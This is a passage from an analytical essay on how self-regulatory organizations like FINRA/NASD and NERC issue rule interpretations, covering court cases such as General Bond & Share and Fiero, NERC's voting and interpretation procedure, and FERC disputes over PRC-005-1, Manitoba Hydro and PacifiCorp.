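FINRA has since become more specific without filing a rule. *GenAI*, the generative AI section of its 2026 annual oversight report, suggests that firms consider how to track AI agents' actions, limit what the agents can do and decide where a person should oversee them. Although FINRA worded these as considerations, Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), written for the law firm's clients, described FINRA as "articulating expectations" for governance, testing and monitoring. A compliance officer who reads that will probably write a policy on AI agents whether or not a rule requires one. In its blog post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA also invited firms to describe how they use agents, so that their answers can inform future guidance.

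This is quick and inexpensive, and it lets FINRA learn about a technology before writing rules for it. But a firm can't easily tell which suggestions it is free to decline. In July 2026 a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers discussed what AI records firms must keep. FINRA and the SEC had no specific requirements, but enforcement had already begun under the older rules, as PYMNTS reported.

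### General Bond & Share v. SEC

In one case, an SRO tried to enforce a notice that it had never filed. The target was General Bond & Share, a Denver securities firm consisting of one man, Samuel Pandolfo. The firm traded stocks listed in the Pink Sheets, a daily publication in which dealers advertised prices for securities. A dealer that listed itself there as a market maker announced that it was willing to buy and sell the stock regularly for its own account.

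Pandolfo charged companies for these listings, usually between $250 and $1,000 each. About 45 companies paid a total of $25,750 between December 1988 and January 1991. Pandolfo said the firm could not have stayed in business in 1989 and 1990 without the money. The SEC found that other traders took a listing as a sign that a dealer was interested in the stock, and had no way to know that this dealer listed stocks mainly for the fee.

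NASD had no rule against such payments. It charged General Bond under Article III, Section 1 of its rules, which required "high standards of commercial honor" and "just and equitable principles of trade." NASD had interpreted the same broad provision in the 5 percent policy.

For a more specific prohibition, the SEC relied mainly on Notice to Members 75-16, which NASD had sent in February 1975. In it, NASD warned that payments from issuers "may be prohibited under existing laws" and advised members to consult a lawyer. The passages the court quoted were about federal securities law, not NASD's own conduct rule, and mentioned that NASD and SEC staff had discussed whether to relax the restrictions. NASD never filed the notice with the SEC.

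In September 1990 NASD's staff told Pandolfo that members could not take these payments and gave him a copy of the notice. He agreed to stop and to refund $500, but did neither. When NASD asked for records in March 1991, he withheld some. NASD expelled the firm, and the SEC upheld the expulsion and fines of $45,750.

In the Tenth Circuit's *General Bond & Share Co. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1994), the firm argued that the conduct rule was too vague to give fair warning about the payments, and that NASD had changed its rules without filing the change. The court accepted the filing argument, so it never decided whether the rule was too vague.

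The SEC conceded that NASD would have had to file the notice if it had issued it after the 1975 amendments. But NASD had issued it a few months before Congress enacted them, and the SEC argued that SROs didn't have to file their existing rules. The court agreed that the amendments were not retroactive. It held that the notice had been invalid from the start, because the Maloney Act of 1938 already required NASD to file additions to its rules, and a new standard of conduct was an addition in any ordinary sense.

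To decide whether the standard was new, the court applied the test that the SEC had used for the 5 percent policy in 1944, which was whether the interpretation only expressed what the rule clearly implied or added a duty. The SEC had found the duty in another NASD rule in 1944, but in 1994 it could cite no other rule against payments from issuers. The court accepted that one could reasonably consider the payments deceptive, but thought reasonable people could disagree about whether "commercial honor" ruled them out. NASD's own notice supported this view, since NASD would hardly have discussed relaxing a ban on obviously dishonorable conduct.

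The court did find that Pandolfo's false promise to stop violated the rule, because any reasonable person would know that deceiving NASD's investigators was contrary to high standards of commercial honor. The rule's wording was therefore clear enough to prohibit lying to NASD but not taking the money. The court upheld the expulsion because of the deception and the missing records, and it upheld a $20,000 fine for failing to respond to NASD. It vacated the other $25,750, which NASD had set to match the listing fees, and told the SEC to reconsider whether the remaining violations could justify any of that amount.

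The clear warning Pandolfo received before the last five payments made no difference, because a warning can answer the complaint that a rule is vague but can't replace the public notice and SEC review that the rule never had. This seems to me the right reading of the statute, though it's slightly odd that a dealer could keep charging fees after his regulator had told him in writing to stop.

NASD could file interpretations of this rule, and the SEC approved one on 29 June 1994. It stopped dealers from trading ahead of their own customers' limit orders, which are orders to trade only at a stated price or better (NASD 1995). NASD then set up a task force to study the likely effects of extending the protection (SEC 1995). In 1997 the SEC also approved a NASD rule that expressly banned payments from issuers, and the ban survives as FINRA Rule 5250.

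### Fiero v. FINRA

The second case was about whether NASD could sue people who didn't pay their fines. NASD did file with the SEC, but as an interpretation that took effect immediately.

In December 2000 a NASD panel expelled Fiero Brothers, a New York securities firm, and barred its owner, John Fiero, from the industry. It also fined them $1 million plus costs. They lost an appeal within NASD, did not appeal to the SEC and did not pay. In 2003 NASD sued to collect the fine in a New York state court, arguing that members had agreed by contract to obey its rules. It won there, but in 2008 New York's highest court held that the case belonged in federal court. The next day the Fieros sued in federal court for a declaration that FINRA, NASD's successor, had no authority to collect fines through the courts.

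FINRA relied partly on a 1990 filing in which NASD announced that it would use other means of collecting fines, including collection agencies and, in appropriate cases, lawsuits. NASD designated the change as a "stated policy" on enforcing an existing rule, so the change needed no approval, and the SEC did not block it.

In *John J. Fiero and Fiero Brothers, Inc. v. FINRA* (2011), the Second Circuit held that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines. The Exchange Act allows SROs to fine members but doesn't mention lawsuits to collect the money, although it gives the SEC detailed powers to go to court. The court also reasoned that FINRA could already enforce its fines by excluding anyone who didn't pay from the industry. NASD had relied on that threat alone for decades, which the court took as evidence that NASD had not believed it could sue.

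The court then considered whether the 1990 filing could have supplied the missing authority. It noted that NASD hadn't claimed to create a new power in the filing and seemed to assume it already had one. Even if the filing had created one, NASD had used the wrong procedure. The court was not bound by NASD's label for the change and looked at its effect. Before 1990, someone who left the industry could leave a fine unpaid, but afterward NASD could get a court judgment against that person. The court called this a new substantive rule affecting members' rights, which required notice, comment and the SEC's approval.

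FINRA's best reply is that the Fieros already owed the money. On that view, the 1990 policy changed only how NASD would collect an existing debt, which is naturally seen as a matter of enforcement. The state trial judge had accepted much the same argument. The federal court's description of a "right" to leave the industry without paying is a little strained, because NASD had never told members that they could do so. But the policy made a large practical difference, because someone who had already been expelled had nothing more to lose from FINRA's usual penalty and could lose a house to a $1 million judgment.

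The decision reversed the ruling against the Fieros and canceled a judgment of slightly over $1 million. The court left open whether FINRA could obtain the same power with a properly approved rule. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Holds That FINRA Cannot Use the Courts* pointed out that, without court enforcement, people whom FINRA has already expelled have little incentive to pay their fines. According to Morgan Lewis' *Second Circuit Rules FINRA Has No Power to Enforce Disciplinary Fines*, the SEC may still sue to enforce a fine that it has affirmed in its own order. The Fieros had never appealed to the SEC, so there was no such order in their case. Morgan Lewis also expected SROs to become more careful about which rule changes they described as routine.

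### Telling an interpretation from a rule

Together, the two decisions suggest a practical test, which compares the new statement with what a careful member would have thought the existing rules alone required or allowed. If the two match, the statement is an interpretation. If the statement gives members a duty they could not have found in the rules, or takes away a freedom the rules had left them, it is a new rule. Neither the SRO's label nor the supervisor's failure to object settles the matter. The SEC let the 1990 filing take effect, and the court still refused to apply it 21 years later.

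The test works well for easy cases, such as whether a chatbot's emails count as correspondence. It is less helpful when the existing rule is very broad, because it isn't clear how strongly the rule must imply the answer. In 1944 the SEC asked what was "clearly implied", while Rule 19b-4 requires only that the implication be reasonable and fair. In *General Bond* the court counted reasonable disagreement against NASD. Applied strictly, that approach would rule out almost every interpretation, because members rarely ask what a rule means unless reasonable people disagree about it.

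The court addressed this danger in a footnote, explaining that NASD could still apply a broad rule to new facts in a disciplinary case, without a filing for each kind of misconduct, as long as the rule fairly implied the result. An SRO can therefore develop a rule's meaning gradually through its decisions. But if it punishes someone for conduct that no earlier case or rule covered, it must still argue that the rule fairly implied the result.

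A decision not to punish can become an interpretation of a rule, even if nothing is written down. In 1950, a NASD committee knew that a dealer was charging a 50 percent mark-up and did not discipline him. NASD later punished him for similar conduct, and the SEC agreed. In *Klein v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal appeals court held that the committee's inaction had amounted to an interpretation of NASD's fair-price rule and that the dealer had reasonably relied on it.

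The faster filing route is also hard to fit into the test. An interpretation that an existing rule fairly implies needs no filing, and after *Fiero* a new substantive rule needs full approval. The faster route must be for statements that add enough to require filing but not enough to change anyone's rights. The requirement to read 10 percent of a chatbot's emails shows how narrow that category is. FINRA could describe the figure as an explanation of "review", which is already a duty, but a firm that had been reading 5 percent would say that its duty had doubled. I would advise FINRA to seek full approval, which could take up to eight months after publication.

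Court review is too slow and too rare to resolve many of these doubts. Nineteen years passed between NASD's notice about issuer payments and the decision in *General Bond*. The challengers in both cases were already out of the industry, so they had little to fear from antagonizing FINRA or NASD. A firm that still has to pass its next examination will usually find it easier to follow a doubtful notice than to challenge it.

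## A request to NERC, from the form to federal approval

A power company that asks NERC what a reliability standard means can get a stronger answer than the letters FINRA's staff write to individual firms. If an industry vote, NERC's board and FERC all approve the answer, NERC attaches it to the standard, and it applies to everyone the standard covers.

Section 7 of NERC's *Standard Processes Manual*, now in its fifth version, sets out the procedure. A reliability standard can run to many pages, but the only binding parts are its numbered requirements and the parts that settle who it covers and when it takes effect. A request can address only the requirements and any attachments they refer to.

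### What a company can ask

Any organization can file a request if the reliability of the grid affects it "directly and materially." That clearly includes the utilities that have to obey the standards, and it seems to include a steel mill that would have to shut down in a blackout. The request must concern a standard that NERC's board has adopted and that is in force or due to take effect. On the form, the organization explains what it wants clarified, the circumstances behind the question, and what would happen if NERC didn't answer.

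NERC will explain what a requirement means, but its answer can't expand the requirement or tell anyone how to comply. Suppose a standard requires utilities to maintain their "batteries." A utility can ask whether that word includes the battery chargers, but not whether testing the chargers every six years would be enough, because answering would mean approving a compliance method. NERC handles such questions through its compliance program and informal guidance. If the standard clearly doesn't cover chargers but the utility thinks it should, the utility must use a different form to propose a new or revised standard.

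This is stricter than the practice at NASD and NFA. NASD's 5 percent policy and NFA's security notice would probably not qualify as interpretations at NERC. The strictness makes NERC's answers less useful to companies, which rarely care about a word for its own sake. A utility that asks about chargers wants to know whether its maintenance schedule is adequate, but NERC will at most tell it whether chargers belong on the schedule.

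NERC's Standards Committee, an elected body that manages the writing of standards, decides which requests go forward. NERC allows it to reject a request on seven grounds:

1. The request seeks approval of a particular way of complying.
2. A current or planned project to revise a standard could deal with the issue.
3. The question is about part of a standard other than a requirement or an attachment.
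4. The record of the standard's development or approval already contains the answer.
5. The request proposes a new or changed standard.
6. The request would alter the standard's scope.
7. The meaning is clear from the words.

The second ground is potentially the broadest, because NERC is nearly always revising something. It makes sense to put the answer into a text that engineers are already rewriting, but the old wording stays in force until they finish, so inspectors still have to apply it.

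The seventh ground is also odd, because a utility and an inspector who disagree about a requirement may well each think the words are clear. If the committee rejects the request on this ground, it has to send the utility a written explanation within ten business days, and the utility can probably tell from it which reading the committee thinks is clear. The utility then has an answer of a sort, though no one has voted on it and FERC hasn't seen it.

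### The eleven steps

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An affected organization files the form | |
| 2 | NERC's staff check that the request is valid and advise the Standards Committee | No limit |
| 3 | The committee accepts or rejects the request | Reasons within 10 business days of a rejection |
| 4 | A team of experts drafts an answer, and staff review its quality | "As soon as practical" |
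| 5 | The committee decides whether to publish the draft | No limit |
| 6 | The public comments and the industry votes | At least 45 days, with voting in the last 10 |
| 7 | The team publishes its responses to the comments | No limit |
| 8 | The industry votes again, unless the last vote was decisive | At least 10 days |
| 9 | NERC's staff check that the answer is still a valid interpretation | No limit |
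| 10 | NERC's board decides whether to adopt the answer | No limit |
| 11 | NERC files the answer with FERC and its Canadian counterparts | No limit |

The comment period and the final ballot together take at least 55 days. If the team has to change its draft significantly, it holds another round of comments and voting, which can be as short as 30 days. There is no limit on the number of rounds, and the steps inside NERC have almost no deadlines.

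A NERC interpretation takes effect only when the regulators approve it. FERC's silence never counts as approval, whereas the SEC's eventually does, so an interpretation can stay pending at FERC indefinitely. FERC can also remand it, in which case NERC's staff ask the original requester whether it still needs an answer, according to NERC's *Guidance Document for Management of Remanded Interpretations* (2024).

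NERC's staff check for validity three times: when the request arrives, before the draft goes out for comment, and after the industry has approved it. Repeating the check is sensible because the people drafting the answer are experts in the equipment and will want to fill any gap they find in a standard. The manual lets them propose a revision of the standard instead of filling the gap in their answer. A team that notices a danger the standard doesn't address can submit a proposed revision along with its answer. It can also propose a revision if the industry votes its answer down and the only way to win the vote would be to change what the requirement covers.

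### Counting the votes

To vote on NERC's standards, companies and individuals register in an industry segment, such as transmission owners, generators or large electricity users. NERC forms a new ballot pool for each proposed standard or interpretation and invites registrants to join it during the first 30 days of the comment period. Nobody can join after voting starts.

A text needs a quorum and a two-thirds majority. At least 75 percent of the pool must respond to make a quorum, and if too few respond in ten days, NERC keeps the ballot open. Abstentions count toward the quorum but don't affect the majority.

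NERC calculates the majority by segment:

weighted approval = sum of (segment's share in favor × segment's weight) ÷ sum of the weights

A segment with ten or more voters has a weight of 1. A smaller segment has a weight of 0.1 for each voter. Suppose three segments vote on an interpretation:

| Segment | In favor | Voters | Share in favor | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 40 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
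| B | 8 | 20 | 40% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | 47 | 65 | 72% | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The weighted result is 1.6 ÷ 2.5, or 64 percent. The interpretation fails, although 72 percent of the voters supported it.

A vote therefore counts for more in a small segment. This interpretation would pass if three opponents in A, two in B or only one in C switched to supporting it. The difference would be even larger without the reduced weight for small segments, since a segment with one voter would count as much as a segment with forty.

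Before the final ballot, NERC includes a vote against a text in the calculation only if the voter gives reasons. If four of B's twelve opponents gave none, B's share in favor would rise to 8 of 16, and the interpretation would get 68 percent. It would then go to a final ballot, where votes against count without reasons, and the same twelve opponents could defeat it by bringing its approval back down to 64 percent. NERC can skip the final ballot if the previous one reached at least 85 percent and the team has tried in good faith to resolve objections, has answered the comments, and is making no more changes.

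Weighting by segment keeps the most common kind of company from deciding the outcome alone. In the example, A's 36 supporters can't impose their reading on a segment that mostly rejects it. It is still strange to let those who have to obey a text vote on what it means. A utility might vote against an answer because it thinks the answer is wrong, or because it thinks the answer is right and would cost $3 million a year. Requiring reasons helps a little, but a company can usually find a respectable one.

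The best defense of the vote is that the voters run the equipment and know how the industry has understood the requirement's wording, and that FERC reviews any answer they approve. If they vote an answer down, FERC does not review it, the requirement stays as unclear as before, and the company that asked must still comply with it.

### Five questions about PRC-005-1

When a tree falls on a high-voltage line, a protection system has to disconnect the line in a fraction of a second, before the current damages transformers or the outage spreads. Relays detect the fault and signal circuit breakers to open, using battery power in case the normal supply has failed. Some parts may go unused for years, so without testing, the owner might not discover that one is broken until a fault occurs.

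PRC-005-1 was one of the 83 standards that FERC approved in March 2007. Under its first requirement, R1, owners of protection systems had to have a maintenance and testing program for them. The program had to include the intervals between tests, the basis for those intervals and a summary of the procedures. The definition of a protection system in NERC's glossary determined which equipment the program had to cover. It listed five items: protective relays, associated communication systems, devices that sense voltage and current, station batteries, and direct-current (DC) control circuitry.

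In 2009, two years after the standard became mandatory, a working group of the eight regional entities asked NERC five questions about this list. The regional entities monitor and enforce compliance with NERC's standards, each in its own part of the grid, so the people in charge of inspections needed help with what inspectors should look for. They deserve credit for asking, since they could have agreed on a reading among themselves and started citing utilities for violating it.

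| Question | NERC's answer |
|---|---|
| Does R1 cover battery chargers? | No. They are vital to the batteries, but the definition doesn't include them. |
| Does it cover auxiliary relays and other sensing devices? | Auxiliary relays only where an owner's tests of its control circuits include them. Devices that respond to something other than electricity, such as a sudden rise in pressure inside a transformer, are outside R1. |
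| Does it cover reclosing relays, which reconnect a line automatically? | No. Restoring a line is not a "protective" function. |
| Does it cover the whole DC control circuit or just the part with relays and similar devices? | The owner's program must address the circuitry, have a basis for how it does so, and follow through. R1 has no more specific requirements. |
| Which communication systems does it cover? | Those that carry the essential signals for disconnecting equipment. NERC gave several examples. |

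The first answer shows how literally NERC applied its rule against expanding a requirement. NERC's experts obviously knew that batteries run down if their charger fails, but the charger wasn't on the list, so an interpretation couldn't add it. The fourth answer is correct but not much help, because the inspectors had asked how much of the circuit a program must cover and learned that R1 doesn't settle it.

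The procedure was quicker in 2009. According to NERC's *Project 2009-10 Interpretation*, the drafting team had 45 days to produce an answer, and a 30-day review preceded the vote, with no public comment period. The board approved the answers on 5 November 2009, and NERC filed them with FERC twelve days later.

### The gap that FERC saw

FERC took thirteen months to respond. On 16 December 2010, it proposed to accept all five answers (*Interpretation of Protection System Reliability Standard*, Federal Register, 2010). It reasoned that they clarified terms NERC hadn't defined elsewhere, didn't conflict with the standard, and would help owners understand it in the same way. But FERC worried that, if NERC had read PRC-005-1 correctly, the standard let owners leave equipment that the grid depended on out of their maintenance and testing programs.

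FERC traced part of the problem to a missing phrase. Before the standards became mandatory, NERC's template for checking maintenance programs had a list of components that "shall include, but are not limited to" relays, instrument transformers, communication systems and batteries. NERC left out "but are not limited to" when it prepared the first standards for FERC's approval. That made the list exhaustive, so an inspector could no longer use the phrase to argue that a charger or a pressure relay belonged in the program.

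This mattered for reclosing relays. Many faults, such as those caused by lightning, are brief, so a relay may reconnect the line automatically, often within a second. If the fault is still there, reconnecting the line sends current back into it, which can damage generators and circuit breakers. FERC's proposal in the Federal Register mentioned an outage involving this problem that cut off more than 4,000 megawatts of generation and several 765-kilovolt lines. A badly maintained reclosing relay can make a fault worse even if, as NERC answered, reconnecting a line isn't "protective" in the ordinary sense of the word.

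FERC proposed to order NERC to revise the standard to cover reclosing relays that affect reliability, all the DC control circuitry that a protection system needs to work properly, and any device designed to sense or act against an abnormal condition that affects reliable operation.

FERC accepted NERC's reading of the standard, which excluded pressure relays, even though it argued that a "protective" relay, on a plain reading, is any relay that protects the grid, whatever it measures. If so, NERC had misread the standard, and FERC could have remanded its answer. Ordering a revision instead was probably fairer to the owners. They would have to start testing the relays after a new standard took effect, but they wouldn't be in violation for having left them out of testing since 2007.

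Commenters generally supported the five answers and opposed the orders to revise the standard, according to FERC's *Interpretation of Protection System Reliability Standard* (Order No. 758, 2012). NERC warned that the first order was so broad that it might cover anything that monitors the grid, including devices that only report a transformer's oil temperature. Several utilities argued that most reclosing relays exist to shorten customers' outages and have little effect on the wider grid.

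In its final order, issued on 3 February 2012, FERC accepted the interpretation and dropped some of its own proposals. It accepted NERC's offer to study which auxiliary relays and devices that sense something other than electricity mattered, and then propose a new or revised standard. It also accepted NERC's promise to add detailed requirements for control circuits to a revision already under way. FERC insisted only that the standard cover reclosing relays, and it adopted two industry suggestions on which ones to include. The International Transmission Company had asked for criteria to identify the relays that mattered, and MidAmerican, another utility group, had wanted owners to include only those that affect the reliability of the grid.

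NERC had offered to deal with the remaining reclosing relays the next time it revised the standard. FERC had some reason not to wait, because the revision under way had failed an industry vote in July 2011 and NERC had just restarted it. FERC told NERC to include the reclosing relays in the restarted project and to submit either the finished work or a schedule by 30 July 2012.

### How long it took

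The interpretation took effect on 14 March 2012, 28 months after NERC's board approved it. The project number shows that the request dates from 2009, so the inspectors waited from about two and a half to just over three years. FERC had the interpretation for more than 26 months of that time. The industry vote caused much less of the delay, though it seems the most cumbersome part of the procedure.

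On the day of the final order, FERC also approved a new definition of a protection system that included battery chargers. By its terms, the definition took effect on 1 April 2013, so the official answer that R1 didn't cover chargers lasted barely a year. The other gaps took longer to close. NERC's *Archived Reliability Standards Under Development* lists separate later projects for reclosing relays, sudden-pressure relays and the devices that supervise automatic reclosing.

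Under today's rules, this request would probably have been rejected on the second of the seven grounds, because a project to revise PRC-005-1 was already under way in 2009 and the Standards Committee could have sent the five questions there. The inspectors would then have had no official interpretation of the old text, and FERC might have taken longer to notice what the text left out. The revised standard might not have arrived any sooner, since the first attempt at it failed in 2011.

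FERC can explain a phrase much faster when the phrase is its own. In June 2025 it ordered NERC to extend a cybersecurity standard across the "CIP-networked environment", where CIP stands for critical infrastructure protection. NERC couldn't tell whether this meant all the traffic on a shared network or only the traffic between the protected devices. It asked FERC on 25 July, and FERC chose the narrower meaning 27 days later, on 21 August, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). No drafting team or ballot pool had to agree on what FERC had meant, and NERC could get on with writing the standard.

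### How many interpretations there have been

NERC's archive of closed projects includes 21 titled as interpretations. Three have project numbers from 2008, fourteen from 2009, one from 2012 and three from 2015. The archive omits the earliest interpretations. FERC approved interpretations of five requirements in July 2008 (FERC 2008). NERC had described its petition, which covered five requirements in four standards, as its first request of this kind.

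NERC has therefore taken up at least 25 requests. Fewer interpretations may have become binding, because the archive lists projects whether or not FERC approved the result. The three latest interpretation projects, numbered 2015, concern two cybersecurity standards and one standard on planning the grid's daily operations. The archive also lists ordinary standards projects numbered as late as 2020, so an outdated page doesn't fully explain the lack of newer interpretations.

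There are two plausible reasons for the decline. Companies had the most questions when the standards first became mandatory, and later revisions answered many of them. Interpretations also take two or three years, so a company that can get informal guidance sooner may not use the form. NERC has sometimes avoided the procedure too. In 2011 it responded to requests from Florida Power & Light and Constellation by revising the standards they had asked about. The companies got better wording, and NERC didn't have to defend an interpretation that could only restate the old wording.

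### The 2026 overhaul

NERC's board has since decided that the whole process for writing standards is too slow. In February 2025 it set up a task force of ten people from the industry and two trustees, with a FERC official as a nonvoting member. The task force made unanimous recommendations a year later, and the board accepted them on 12 February 2026.

According to MRO's *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*, the recommendations would change how NERC starts work on a standard, how it writes one and how the industry approves it. Twice a year, NERC would review proposals and decide which to pursue. In *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, Mitchell (2026) says that drafting teams would draw on pools of experts and urgent projects would have a faster route. The industry would have more say early on, so that the vote would mostly confirm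 an existing agreement. A standing body of around 24 members would cast that vote, instead of a new and much larger pool for each project.

Recent ballots show why the board wanted a change. In December 2022, after a rise in attacks on substations, FERC told NERC to examine its physical security standard. NERC's first draft of a new version got 11.67 percent approval in July 2024. Later drafts got 47 percent, 57 percent and finally, in May 2026, 79 percent. Approval of a new standard on reporting failures at solar plants and similar facilities rose from 32 percent in 2023 to 91 percent in January 2026. A supporter of the overhaul would point to the years of delay. An opponent could reply that the first drafts were evidently poor and that the large pool was right to reject them.

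The present process sometimes moves quickly. The cybersecurity standard that FERC ordered in June 2025 passed its final ballot in March 2026, less than eight months after NERC's Standards Committee accepted the project. FERC had set a deadline and already decided most of what the standard should cover. This suggests that part of the delay on other standards comes from disagreement about what they should do. A smaller group of voters could end the debate sooner without necessarily resolving that disagreement.

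Data centers have added to the pressure. According to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*, FERC directed NERC on 16 July 2026 to file standards for large computing loads and to revise its rules so that it can register the companies responsible for them. Data center operators that must register would have to follow NERC's standards, so some AI companies may be subject to an SRO for electricity before one exists for AI safety.

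Some utilities dislike the plan. According to Curry, in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?*, they worry that NERC will write standards quickly and then have to fix them, and that their experts will have more early reviews with less time for each. They also object that merging the voting segments would give individual companies less of a voice, and that 24 people may not know enough about the whole industry. Part of this complaint is justified, because nine people could block a standard if each of the 24 had one vote and the two-thirds threshold stayed.

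The case for a small body is stronger for interpretations than for new standards. A new standard imposes costs on companies that had no such duty before, so they have a good claim to a vote. An interpretation is supposed to clarify an existing duty, which requires knowledge and consistency more than representation. The same 24 people would be more likely than a pool formed anew for each project to remember how they had read a similar phrase two years earlier.

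As of June 2026, the overhaul had not reached FERC, which must approve changes to NERC's rules. NERC had published a first draft of the new rules for informal comment from 18 May to 17 June. NERC said it planned to take the final version to its board in the spring of 2027, and it could file that version with FERC only afterward.

Section 7 will have to change at least in part. NERC intends to abolish the Standards Committee, which now accepts or rejects each request and decides whether a draft answer can go out for comment. A new subcommittee will oversee the development of standards and is the obvious candidate to take over both decisions. Because NERC ballots interpretations the same way as standards, the smaller body would presumably vote on them too, unless the new rules make an exception. The board has asked the Standards Committee to put the revised manual out for comment and run the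 industry vote on it.

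## Interpretations that FERC or the power industry resisted

FERC handles a NERC interpretation much as it handles a new standard. It can approve the text, remand it or order NERC to write a better standard, but unlike the SEC, it can't amend the text itself. FERC may approve a text under Section 215 of the Federal Power Act if the text is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. In deciding this, FERC gives due weight to NERC's technical expertise.

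FERC has been willing to order changes to standards. When it approved the first 83 mandatory standards in March 2007, it told NERC to modify 56 of them (Federal Register, 2010). Interpretations are more awkward. FERC can enforce a standard without NERC's help, and to do so it must decide what the standard means. But if it rejects a lenient reading and adopts a stricter one, it comes close to writing the standard itself.

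FERC agreed with most of NERC's interpretations. In March 2010, for example, it accepted that "ports" in a cybersecurity standard meant software connections, not the sockets on a computer, according to the Energy Bar Association's *Report of the System Reliability and Planning Committee* (2011). The association's *Report of System Reliability & Planning Committee* (2013), which covers July 2011 to June 2013, lists eight orders approving interpretations. Interpretations requested by Manitoba Hydro, PacifiCorp and Duke Energy met more resistance.

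### Manitoba Hydro and "degraded"

A special protection system is an automatic scheme that keeps the grid stable after something fails. Ordinary protection disconnects a damaged line, while a special protection system might also cut a power station's output so the remaining lines don't overload. Companies use these schemes because they are cheaper than building more lines. The schemes have two communication channels, so one can carry the signals if the other fails.

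Two standards required companies operating transmission lines to share information about degraded systems. Under IRO-005-1, a company had to tell its reliability coordinator, which monitors a wider area of the grid, about "any degradation or potential failure to operate as expected." Under TOP-005-1, it had to give its neighbors data about "degraded" systems if they asked. On 28 November 2008, Manitoba Hydro, a Canadian utility, asked NERC whether a system was degraded if only one of its channels was working.

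Manitoba Hydro thought a company should not have to report the loss of one channel, because the system needs only one to do its job. In the engineering dictionary it cited, one example of degraded equipment is equipment that has effectively lost the ability to perform its function, but the same entry also includes failures that are "gradual, or partial or both." NERC's interpretation was close to what Manitoba Hydro wanted. It required a company to report a lost channel only if the loss would stop the system from operating as designed. NERC's board approved this interpretation under its rule against expanding a standard, which it called "strict construction."

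The answer was easy to apply but didn't fit the text very well. Companies already had to report a "potential failure", so if a system is degraded only when it will fail, the word "degradation" adds almost nothing. Most people would agree that a car running on its spare tire is in worse shape than before, even though it can finish the trip.

In December 2010 FERC called NERC's reading reasonable and proposed to approve it. But in the same Federal Register notice, FERC wrote that a system with one channel left was in "some state less than the normal secure state", which is close to a definition of "degraded." It proposed to order NERC to change both standards so that companies would have to report the loss.

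FERC was worried about a second failure. If the two channels fail independently and each is out of service 1 percent of the time, both will be out 0.01 percent of the time. But once an operator knows that one channel is out, the chance that the other is out too is 1 percent, a hundred times higher.

The industry objected to the proposed order, not to the interpretation. NERC and an association of grid operators replied that a coordinator wouldn't run the grid any more cautiously after learning about a lost channel. The Bonneville Power Administration had more than 600 channels for these systems and said that it lost them "frequently", so its dispatchers would have had to send many reports. Several commenters pointed out that coordinators could demand the information under other standards. Entergy, another utility, said that coordinators "already have it." If so, the reports seem unlikely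 to have overwhelmed anyone, unless the existing data arrived automatically and the new reports would not.

FERC gave way on 21 April 2011, when its *Electric Reliability Organization Interpretations of Interconnection Reliability Operations and Coordination* (2011) approved NERC's reading and dropped the order for a better standard. NERC and the industry saw no gap, and FERC decided to "rely on their expert opinion". Those experts worked for the companies that would have had to write the reports, but they also knew what a coordinator does with a report. The result is defensible, though a coordinator still has to think of asking. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had complained that NERC should have explained what "degraded" does mean, and the final interpretation didn't explain it.

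### PacifiCorp and backup protection

Transmission planners use computer simulations to check several years in advance that the grid will withstand failures. Standard TPL-002-0 required the grid to be able to supply all projected demand after losing a single element, such as one line. Separate standards set lower performance requirements for multiple failures and extreme events.

One line of TPL-002-0 told planners to include the effects of protection systems, "including any backup or redundant systems." PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, asked NERC whether this meant planners had to assume that the protection system itself might fail. It made the request on 12 January 2009, according to the March 2010 version of FERC's *Interpretation of Transmission Planning Reliability Standard*. PacifiCorp feared that such a requirement would make planners treat some combined failures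 as single ones. In the request, which NERC (2009) published, it argued that companies would have to invest much more without a proportional gain in reliability.

NERC answered that planners could assume that protection systems worked. The standard's table described faults with "normal clearing", which means the protection system disconnects the fault as designed and on time. Planners had to simulate the loss of everything a working protection system would disconnect, but they could leave its failures to the other planning standards.

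FERC proposed to replace this answer with its own reading. Planners would also have to study what happened if a main protection system with no duplicate failed, leaving the grid dependent on slower or less precise backup. The text gave this reading some support, because if the main protection always works, the backup never acts and planners have no backup effects to include.

NERC replied that it had split one voluntary planning standard into four mandatory ones, leaving the line about backup in some places where it had little application. In TPL-002-0, the line mattered when the main protection was out of service for maintenance, which planners did have to consider. According to the Energy Bar Association, NERC also argued that FERC's reading contradicted the text and that FERC was exceeding its authority over the development of standards.

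Almost all of the 27 organizations that commented supported NERC. Trade associations estimated that FERC's reading would force companies to install fully redundant protection, which would cost $24 billion and take 10 to 20 years to build. One exception, the International Transmission Companies, called FERC's approach reasonable but asked for enough time to comply.

FERC replied that it had never meant to require full redundancy, only a study. The distinction matters less than it seems, because under TPL-002-0 a planner had to show that the grid could supply everyone in the situations it studied. If a study showed that the grid couldn't, someone would have had to fix the problem. The $24 billion estimate was probably too high, since many studies would have found no problem, but the cost would have included these fixes as well as the extra simulations.

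FERC had also promised not to penalize companies for following a different interpretation before its own took effect. That was fair to them, but it made the proposal look even more like a new standard, because if TPL-002-0 had always required these studies, the companies that skipped them had been violating it since 2007.

FERC approved NERC's interpretation on 15 September 2011, in the final version of its *Interpretation of Transmission Planning Reliability Standard* (2011). It still thought the failure of a single protection component could be a danger, but agreed that planners didn't have to study it under this line of the standard. At the trade associations' suggestion, it sent its staff to discuss the problem with NERC's experts. It also gave NERC six months to say whether the problem needed more work and where.

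The discussion led NERC to file an interpretation in April 2013 that addressed FERC's concern about single points of failure. It interpreted the standards on multiple failures and extreme events, and FERC approved it ten weeks later. According to the Energy Bar Association, planners may use "engineering judgment" to choose which component failures to model. The right standards therefore covered the concern within two years of FERC's retreat, although a phrase like "engineering judgment" tends to lead to requests for interpretation.

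### Duke Energy and "essential"

NERC's early cybersecurity standards protected only some of a utility's computers. Under CIP-002, a utility first listed its critical assets, such as control centers, and then the computers and other devices "essential to the operation" of each asset. Devices on the second list needed the protections in the other cybersecurity standards.

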